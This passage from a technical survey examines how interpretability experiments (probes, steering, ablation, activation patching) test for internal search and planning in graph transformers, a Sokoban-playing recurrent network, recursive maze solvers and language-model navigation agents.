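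They propose that the model uses *path merging*, which is similar to the doubling scheme described earlier for the corridor. In each layer, a node takes another node at the edge of its reachable set and adds that node's reachable set to its own. The model may also store the sets in reverse, with each node recording the nodes that can reach it.

To test this, Saparov and colleagues reconstruct a graph of the computation separately for each input:

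1. They run the model and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight of the final token first to zero and then to a large value. A weight counts as important if either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold.
3. They do the same in the earlier layers, where a weight also counts if changing it alters one of the important weights in the last layer.
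4. For each important weight, they find out which parts of the input it depends on. They replace one node's name with a name that doesn't occur in the graph, or erase the position of one token, and check whether the match between query and key changes. They hold the attention in earlier layers fixed while doing this.
5. They join the important weights into chains from the first layer to the last. A weight stays in only if the information it depends on could have arrived through earlier links, and only if it leads to the answer.

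An input counts as explained if, for every node on the route, an unbroken series of merges carries that node's information from the first layer to the final token. In a test on 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead, path merging reportedly explained almost all of them in the trained models. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network with random weights, so it doesn't find merges in every network.

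However, the method discards attention operations that neither merge paths nor copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. An explained input therefore contains a complete series of merges, but other operations may also have contributed to the answer. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

Many of the merges did not use the largest sets available. Larger merges were unnecessary because repeated doubling over six layers would cover more than 30 moves, and the longest lookahead in these graphs was 20. This fits the models' limited generalisation. One trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer, whereas a model that always doubled should have gone further.

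None of these steps exchanges a stored reachable set. The perturbations change attention weights and input features, and they show that a later lookup depends on, for example, the name of node 5. They don't show that the model would use a different reachable set if the experimenter substituted one in the vector. An interchange would copy one node's vector, after a chosen layer, from a graph that lacks one edge into a run on the full graph, and check which other nodes lose access to the nodes beyond that edge.

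Such a patch would also show whether each node records the nodes it can reach or the nodes that can reach it. In the first case, the change should spread to nodes that lead to the patched one, and in the second, to nodes that the patched one leads to. Because the merges are irregular, doubling gives only an upper limit on how far the change can travel in each layer. An exact prediction would need the reconstructed computation for that particular input.

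### What theory says about learning to search

Theoretical results have confirmed parts of this account. Ma and Sojoudi, whose hand-set transformer doubles its reachable sets at every layer, also proved limits on what shallow models can do. They define a model's size as the number of attention heads times the vector length times the bits per entry. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size on the order of *N*² to perform depth-first search, while *N* log *N* is enough for a two-layer one.

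They also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn such a search by training on relabelled copies of a single small graph, starting from suitable initial weights. In the limit of long training, the transformer chooses a valid move at every point of a depth-first search on any graph with the same number of nodes. The proof assumes that the first layer and part of the second are fixed, and that only the matrices that determine where attention goes are trained. In a test with 16 nodes, the errors on 300 random graphs shrank at the predicted rates.

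Because this two-layer model does not merge reachable sets, the proof doesn't show that training leads to path merging.

Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model writes down each node as it visits it, including when it backs up, and one of its attention heads rules out every node that already appears in this text. An experimenter could therefore change the visited set by editing the text, without patching any activations. If the search is at node *n* and we insert a visit to its neighbour *v* followed by a return to *n*, then *v* counts as visited. The other head, which finds the way back, cancels completed detours, so the path for backing up stays the same. If the model is doing depth-first search, it should now skip *v* and everything that it could have reached only through *v*.

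## Experiments on plans and values stored cell by cell in grid worlds

If a network keeps one vector per square, an experimenter can change the vector for a single square, which is hard to do in a latent thought that holds a whole set. Most experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto target squares. The worker can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have an open area of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets.

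The network is usually a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and runs through them three times before every move. It learns by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. It still solves more levels if it receives the first picture several times before it has to move. This improvement is consistent with search, but extra time could also help a network that applies a slow set of rules of thumb.

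### Editing a direction at one square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two variables at every square: the direction in which the next box will leave the square, and the direction in which the worker will next move onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on future moves, so the experimenters could label a square only after the network had finished the level.

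A linear probe given only the 32 numbers at one square predicted both variables far better than a probe given the picture of the level. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each square's entry at that square.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the worker can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which one box has a short and a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chooses the short way. At every move, the experimenters added the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short way. They also added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long way, until the worker or box had passed it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long way:

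| Edited layer | Worker's path | Worker's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had the same size as the real ones. On the worker's path, their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so some must have worked quite often. This may be because the edits disturb the short path at every move, whatever their direction.

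The long way received a direction only at its start, so the network had to fill in the other squares itself. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the probes decode a connected plan along the long way after four moves, but they do not count how often this happened. The success rates are indirect evidence that the rest of the plan re-formed. However, the "never" edits also kept the short way closed throughout. Without these edits, success fell, and it fell much further for the worker's path than for the box's route.

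A different set of 200 levels avoids part of this problem. In these levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the worker needs later, and the network solves none of them unless it gets extra time at the start. Adding a direction at one or two squares, with no "never" edits, let the network solve levels that it otherwise failed. Such an edit can therefore replace some of the computation that the network would have done with more time.

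Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had meanwhile tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α. If **h** is the activation vector at the square and **p** the probe's vector for that direction, the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})}{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2}\,\mathbf{p}$$

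They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, and in 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without an obvious dead end. For the worker's direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

When the editing stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this happened because they edited only the square that the box or worker was on, so the other squares still held the old plan. A single edited direction can conflict with the rest of the route, just as a patched frontier can conflict with the visited set. The network also receives the current picture at every move, which it can use to repair its plan.

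### Channels that mark a path

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan can be read without probes because individual channels hold it. They inspected all 96 hidden channels across the three layers and identified 59 that they call *path channels*. Of these, 20 mark the paths of boxes, 10 mark the worker's path, and 29 combine several directions. If a channel for "box right" is high at a square, a box on that square will be pushed right. Most of the remaining channels hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

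Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network can therefore store two plans for one square. If one box will move right through the square and another will later move down through it, a long-term "down" channel stores the second push until the first is over.

The map in a channel can be shifted by up to two squares relative to the level, and different channels have different shifts. An experimenter who tries to patch a square by copying the channel's value at that square could therefore edit the plan for another square. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's shift by testing which shift made the channel easiest to predict from the level and the later moves.

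To test whether the channels carry the plan from one move to the next, they erased the stored values and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of erased channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also edited the channels directly, on 10,000 moves, to make the network take another action:

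| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the worker's square | 98.9% |
| Box and worker paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Worker paths | 53.2% |
| Box direction through the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Worker direction through the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because they come from channels that hold the action the network is about to take, and changing those is close to changing the output. The box paths are more interesting because they also describe pushes many moves ahead. But this test counts only the next action, so even a score of 86.3% doesn't show that later squares changed to match.

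The network's hidden state matters more than its cell state, the other recurrent array. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each move lowered the share of levels solved by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state prevented the network from solving any levels. Bush and colleagues successfully edited the cell state of another trained DRC, so the better array to patch may differ between networks.

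### How a plan differs from a frontier or a value map

Take a corridor of cells 0 to 6, with a box at cell 1, its target at cell 5, and the worker at cell 0. The finished plan has an arrow at each of the four cells from which the worker will push the box. If we ignore where the worker has to stand, a search for the box's route would hold the following:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
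| Path plan | never | right | right | right | right | never | never |
| Frontier two steps from the box | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Distance to the target | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The plan contains a decision for each cell on one route and nothing about the alternatives. It has no instruction for a box at cell 6, while the value map indicates a move to cell 5, which has a smaller distance. The frontier contains neither directions nor a route. Its entries change as the search proceeds, while the plan can stay the same until the worker has carried out part of it.

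After a patch to a frontier or value map, an experimenter can predict the next state exactly from the update rule. A finished plan has no update rule of its own, so predicting the effect of a patch requires a hypothesis about how the network builds plans. For example, if we change the arrow at cell 3 to "never", the network might restore it, look for a detour or leave a gap, and all three are possible for a network that stores plans.

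### How the network extends and prunes a path

Part of that hypothesis comes from the weights between channels. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network starts short path segments next to boxes and targets. *Plan extension kernels*, patterns in the convolution weights, then lengthen each segment one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. In the corridor, the first arrows would appear at cells 1 and 4 and the next at cells 2 and 3, where the two segments meet.

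A half-built plan therefore resembles the visited sets of two searches, one from each end, with a direction attached to every cell. The network also differs from breadth-first search in three ways. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the network tends to extend a path straight ahead until something blocks the way. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, which leaves one route. The network can also remove squares from a plan, whereas a visited set only grows. Walls produce negative activations, and the extension kernels carry these back along the path until another route can replace it.

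The researchers tested this pruning by changing the sign of the negative activations at a wall. On one 20 by 20 level, a segment growing backwards from the target normally runs into a wall and retreats. With the sign changed, the segment stayed and the finished plan went through the wall. They then repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which the plan at a square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square became negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing a rival direction.

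This is the most direct test of spread in the Sokoban studies, because it changes one square and reads another. But it covers only a single step between neighbours, in cases where pruning had already happened, and the new value comes from changing a sign rather than from another run.

Taufeeque and colleagues also set the whole starting plan by hand. They used a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of length 13 and the other of length 7, and wrote both into the network's hidden state with the last two squares of each missing. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

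If the network used a map of distances, it would choose the short route both times. Instead, it seems to choose whichever route connects first, or the one with the stronger activation if both connect at the same time. In an ordinary run, shorter routes usually connect sooner, so the network usually finds a short route without storing its length. Breadth-first search also depends on the step of arrival, but it would have produced a tie in the first case. The experiment used only one level, but the two kinds of search state predict different results there, which is rare in this literature.

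Another experiment counts against the idea that the network recomputes a value map at every step. In five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall after the network had begun to act, which opened a shorter route for a box. The network switched to the new route in three examples and kept its old plan in two. Value iteration that rereads the walls would find the shorter route every time, given enough sweeps. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching, though five chosen examples can't show how common this is.

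### Making plans travel farther

The DRC learns on 10 by 10 grids, including the outer walls, and its plans fade if they have to travel much farther. On a 40 by 40 version of the level with the retreating segment, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The plan then travelled farther without fading, and the network solved the level. The same change raised the largest zigzag level that it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4. Its detailed account gives 1.2, and describes the network at 1.4 as stuck in a loop, with chaotic activations elsewhere.)

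This intervention changes the update rule instead of the search state. Strengthening these weights had the predicted effect, which supports the claim that they carry the plan from square to square, but it doesn't show what an individual square contains. The fading also has a different cause from the decay predicted for a patch in value iteration, because here the unpatched plan weakens with length.

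Each convolution reaches one square in every direction, and nine layers run in sequence before each move, so a change can spread at most nine squares per move through the convolutions. But the network also computes each channel's average and maximum over the whole grid and feeds them into its next tick. A patch could therefore affect distant squares on the next tick, and such an effect would not by itself rule out a local search.

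Bush and colleagues have a behavioural estimate of this speed for their own DRC, though no one has measured it after a patch. They used levels in which the network has to plan back through a corridor before its first push. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Each extra step contains three ticks, so lengthening the corridor from 10 to 14 squares added about three ticks.

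All the Sokoban interventions so far are steering, ablation or values set by hand. An interchange experiment would copy the path channels from a run on a second level, such as one with a wall in a different place, into the original run. It would then compare the network's next few ticks with the predictions of a written version of the extension and pruning rules. Taufeeque and colleagues describe enough of these rules to start writing that version, but they can't yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes.

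### Noise at one cell of a recursive maze solver

The DRC's convolutions force most of its computation to be local, whereas attention in a transformer can connect any two cells in a single layer. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) measures how local the computation is in two small transformers that solve grid puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) keeps two vectors for each cell and updates the low-level one several times for each update of the high-level one. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has the same two vectors but updates both with one shared module.

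The experimenters added random noise to the vector of one cell *v* and measured the change in the vector of every cell *u*, written *A(u, v)*. *Interaction locality* is the share of the total change that falls within a neighbourhood *N(v)* chosen in advance:

$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A(u,v)}{\sum_{u} A(u,v)}$$

In mazes, the neighbourhood is the cell itself and the cells next to it along the path. In Sudoku, it is the 3 by 3 box. In ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, it is the connected object of one colour. The random baseline is the share that neighbourhoods of the same size would receive if position made no difference. A Sudoku box contains 9 of 81 cells, so its baseline is 0.111.

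For noise in the high-level state, measured in the same state within one cycle, the average scores were:

| Model | Task | Locality | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Maze | 0.373 | 0.026 |
| TRM | Maze | 0.580 | 0.026 |
| HRM | Sudoku | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| TRM | Sudoku | 0.193 | 0.111 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 0.619 | 0.384 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 0.754 | 0.314 |

All six scores are above the baseline, most clearly in mazes. For TRM on mazes, the low-level state scored only 0.032 and the high-level state, when measured across cycles, scored 0.039, both barely above the baseline. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the high-level state tends to write information locally and that repeated cycles then spread it more widely. One might have guessed instead that the high-level state does the global planning.

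The locality formula does not measure how much information moves between cells. Suppose noise at one cell causes a total change of 10 units. If 6 units remain at that cell, 1 reaches each of its two neighbours and 2 go elsewhere, the locality is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if none remain at the cell and each neighbour receives 4, which looks more like an advancing frontier. For HRM on mazes, the effect was concentrated at the noisy cell, so its locality score is weak evidence about whether neighbours exchange a search state.

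Another measure in the same paper estimates how much of the effect of an infinitesimal change stays at the cell where the change was made. By that measure, HRM's low-level output on mazes (0.331) is more local than its high-level output (0.225). The ranking of the two states therefore depends on the size of the disturbance or on the measure.

Even a perfect measure of spread would show only how far a disturbance travels, because random noise has no counterpart in either search algorithm. The formula also ignores the direction of each change, so a network that passes frontier marks from cell to cell could get the same score as one that passes wall colours. Copying in a cell's vector from a maze where that cell is on the frontier would use the same procedure and give a prediction for its neighbours.

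### Copying a state from another maze

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, copied states between mazes, but they exchanged the states of all cells at once. They used the published HRM for 30-by-30-cell mazes and ran it for 16 steps, each with several updates. They then replaced either the low-level or the high-level state with the corresponding state from a different maze and counted how often the output was still a valid path.

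Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze at step 4 or later lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, where it lowered the share by 26 points. Setting the low-level state to zero at a single step never lowered the share by more than 4.5 points. That replacing the low-level state had a much larger effect than zeroing it suggests that this state holds maze-specific information that the network later uses.

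It is less clear what the high-level state holds. Rodrigues and Kang describe it as an intermediate representation of the path. But their maze score measures only damage to the path, and an invalid path could result from copying a route, a frontier or walls, or from a state that the network can't process. They didn't run an algorithm to predict where the new path should go. On Sudoku, they found that a copied high-level state moved the output towards the puzzle it was copied from, even overwriting some of the given digits, so at least some of the content was transferred.

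HRM receives the maze again at every low-level update, like the networks of Bansal and colleagues that recovered from a swapped state. If each exchange overwrote the state only once, HRM did not repair the damage from step 4 in the 11 steps that remained. That would be evidence against the network keeping a value map that it continually corrects, although its learned updates could differ from value iteration in many ways.

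The same study is a warning about probes. After the last step, linear probes on the high-level state could tell with 95.7% accuracy whether the output would be a valid path from start to goal, and with 86.6% accuracy whether it would be optimal. The experimenters then removed each probe's direction from the activations:

$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

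where **z** is the state and **w** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. On both mazes and Sudoku, this did about as much damage as removing a random direction, which was very little.

Despite this result, the network may still use the information. HRM's vectors have 512 dimensions, and a copy could remain in other dimensions. Also, whether a finished path is valid is a property of the result, and a network doesn't need to look it up to find a path. The maze probes covered walls, free cells, membership of the path and properties of the whole path, but neither the frontier nor the distance to the goal. The null result is therefore a reason not to trust these probes, but it provides little evidence about whether HRM has a search state.

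Rodrigues and Kang next tried *sparse autoencoders*, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid maze paths by 2.99 percentage points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state, but acknowledge that ranking features by activity may be a poor way to find the ones that matter.

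### Values of four moves in language-model agents

In language models, too, a probe can read a variable that the output doesn't follow. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a navigation task on 5-by-5 grids. Each model saw only the four cells next to it, kept a record of what it had seen, and had 24 moves to reach the goal. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 12.6% of maps and the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, on 58.1%. In many runs, the model repeated the same two moves in a loop.

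For each of the four moves, the experimenters calculated the shortest remaining distance to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. They trained a linear probe to read all four numbers from the activations at the end of the prompt, and compared the probe's best move with the one the model preferred:

| Model | Both right | Probe right, action wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
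| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |

In the remaining states (at most 1.8%), the action was right and the probe was wrong. Luo and colleagues call this gap *value-policy dissociation*, meaning that the model contains the information needed to choose well but often chooses badly.

The probe may instead be working out the best move itself. The researchers could also read the partial map from the activations very accurately, and on such a small grid, a probe may need only the goal's direction and the nearby blocked cells to find the best move, even if the model never combines them into a value. The probe did well where the straight-line direction was misleading and the model needed a detour, so it wasn't following only the goal's direction, but it could still have been using nearby obstacles as well.

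Interventions can help here. The simplest one pushes the activations along the directions that the probe reads, so as to make one move look better than another. This had weak and inconsistent effects on the model's preferences. Luo and colleagues then learned a different edit from pairs of observations that were the same except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in the four values, Δ**v**, and the change in the activations, Δ**h**. They fitted a matrix *B* so that

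$$\Delta\mathbf{h} \approx B\,\Delta\mathbf{v}$$

To make one move look better by a chosen amount δ**v**, they added *B* δ**v** to the activations. These edits shifted the model's preferences more consistently than the probe directions did, especially in later layers.

The two methods can differ because a probe needs only one direction that predicts the value, while blocking a cell changes everything in the activations that depends on that cell. The rest of the model may use some of those other changes. So the blocked-cell edit, though it works better, doesn't isolate the value. It may also carry information that a particular neighbouring cell is blocked, which could discourage a move without any estimate of distance.

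This is still steering, because *B* averages over many pairs and the experimenter chooses the size of the change. The blocked-or-free pairs would also suit an interchange intervention. An experimenter could copy activations from the blocked version into the run with the free cell and check whether the model's preference changes as shortest-path distances predict. The most useful pairs would have the blocked cell several moves away, so that the model couldn't be responding merely to an adjacent obstacle.

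The readout gives values for only the four moves from the model's current position, not for all 25 cells. Value iteration computes these four numbers from the neighbouring cells' values just before the agent acts. Many different maps give the same four numbers, and a change to them can't spread to other cells. The experiment therefore bears on how a model turns values into an action, but it doesn't show whether the model has a value map or performs sweeps.

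### When a whole route appears at once

The DRC's plans visibly grow from boxes and targets, so it is natural to describe them as a search. But in an image model from February 2026 that solves mazes, the whole route appeared at once in 20 of 20 solutions. HRM is similar in one respect, since Rodrigues and Kang found that its maze solutions largely settle after the first recurrent update, and Miyanishi and Morimura could read much of the final path after the first step.

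A network that outputs the whole route at once could still be searching internally. Breadth-first search can't determine which visited cells belong to the route until it reaches the goal, so a network could finish the search before it draws anything. Simultaneous output is evidence against a network that writes each part of the route into its output as soon as the search reaches that part.

It could even find every cell of the route in the same step. Suppose that in the T-shaped maze (P, Q and R across the top, S and T below Q) a network has one map of distances from the start, P, and another of distances to the goal, T:

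| Cell | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| To the goal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The shortest route takes 3 moves, and a cell lies on a shortest route exactly when its two distances add up to 3. Once both maps are finished, the network can compare every sum with 3 and mark P, Q, S and T together. The route would then appear in the output all at once, although two searches had spread through the maze one ring at a time.

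Gradual output is equally ambiguous, because a network might work out the route as it draws, or it might have the whole route before it starts and then draw it from one end. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to patch the activations while the output is still blank. The movable wall of the two-corridor maze would suit this test. For HRM, most of these patches would have to be made during the first step, since the solution has largely settled after that.

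### The grid experiments compared

Only the experiment that exchanged whole HRM states copied content from another run, and it used no algorithm to predict the result for mazes. No study listed here copied a single cell's entry from another run and traced the change to neighbouring cells.

| System and study | Variable | Whole-array or cell-level | Type of intervention | Spread tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
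| Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction at the current square | Cell-level | Steering with a probe | No, only whether the next move changed |
| Sokoban network, Bush and colleagues | Directions at chosen squares | Cell-level, several squares | Steering with a probe | In examples, without a count |
| Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Path channels | Whole-array | Ablation of stored values | No |
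| Same | Path channels | Cell-level | Values set by hand | No, only the next action |
| Same | Negative mark at one square | Cell-level | Change of sign | Yes, to a neighbouring square |
| Same | Two nearly complete routes | Whole plan | Values set by hand | Yes, on one level |
| HRM and TRM, Miyanishi and Morimura | All activations at one cell | Cell-level | Noise | Yes, but only the size of the change |
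| HRM, Rodrigues and Kang | Low-level or high-level state | Whole-array | Copied from another maze | No, only the final path |
| Same | Direction read by a probe | One direction in the state | Ablation | No |
| Language-model agents, Luo and colleagues | Values of four moves | Neither, one shared vector | Steering | No |
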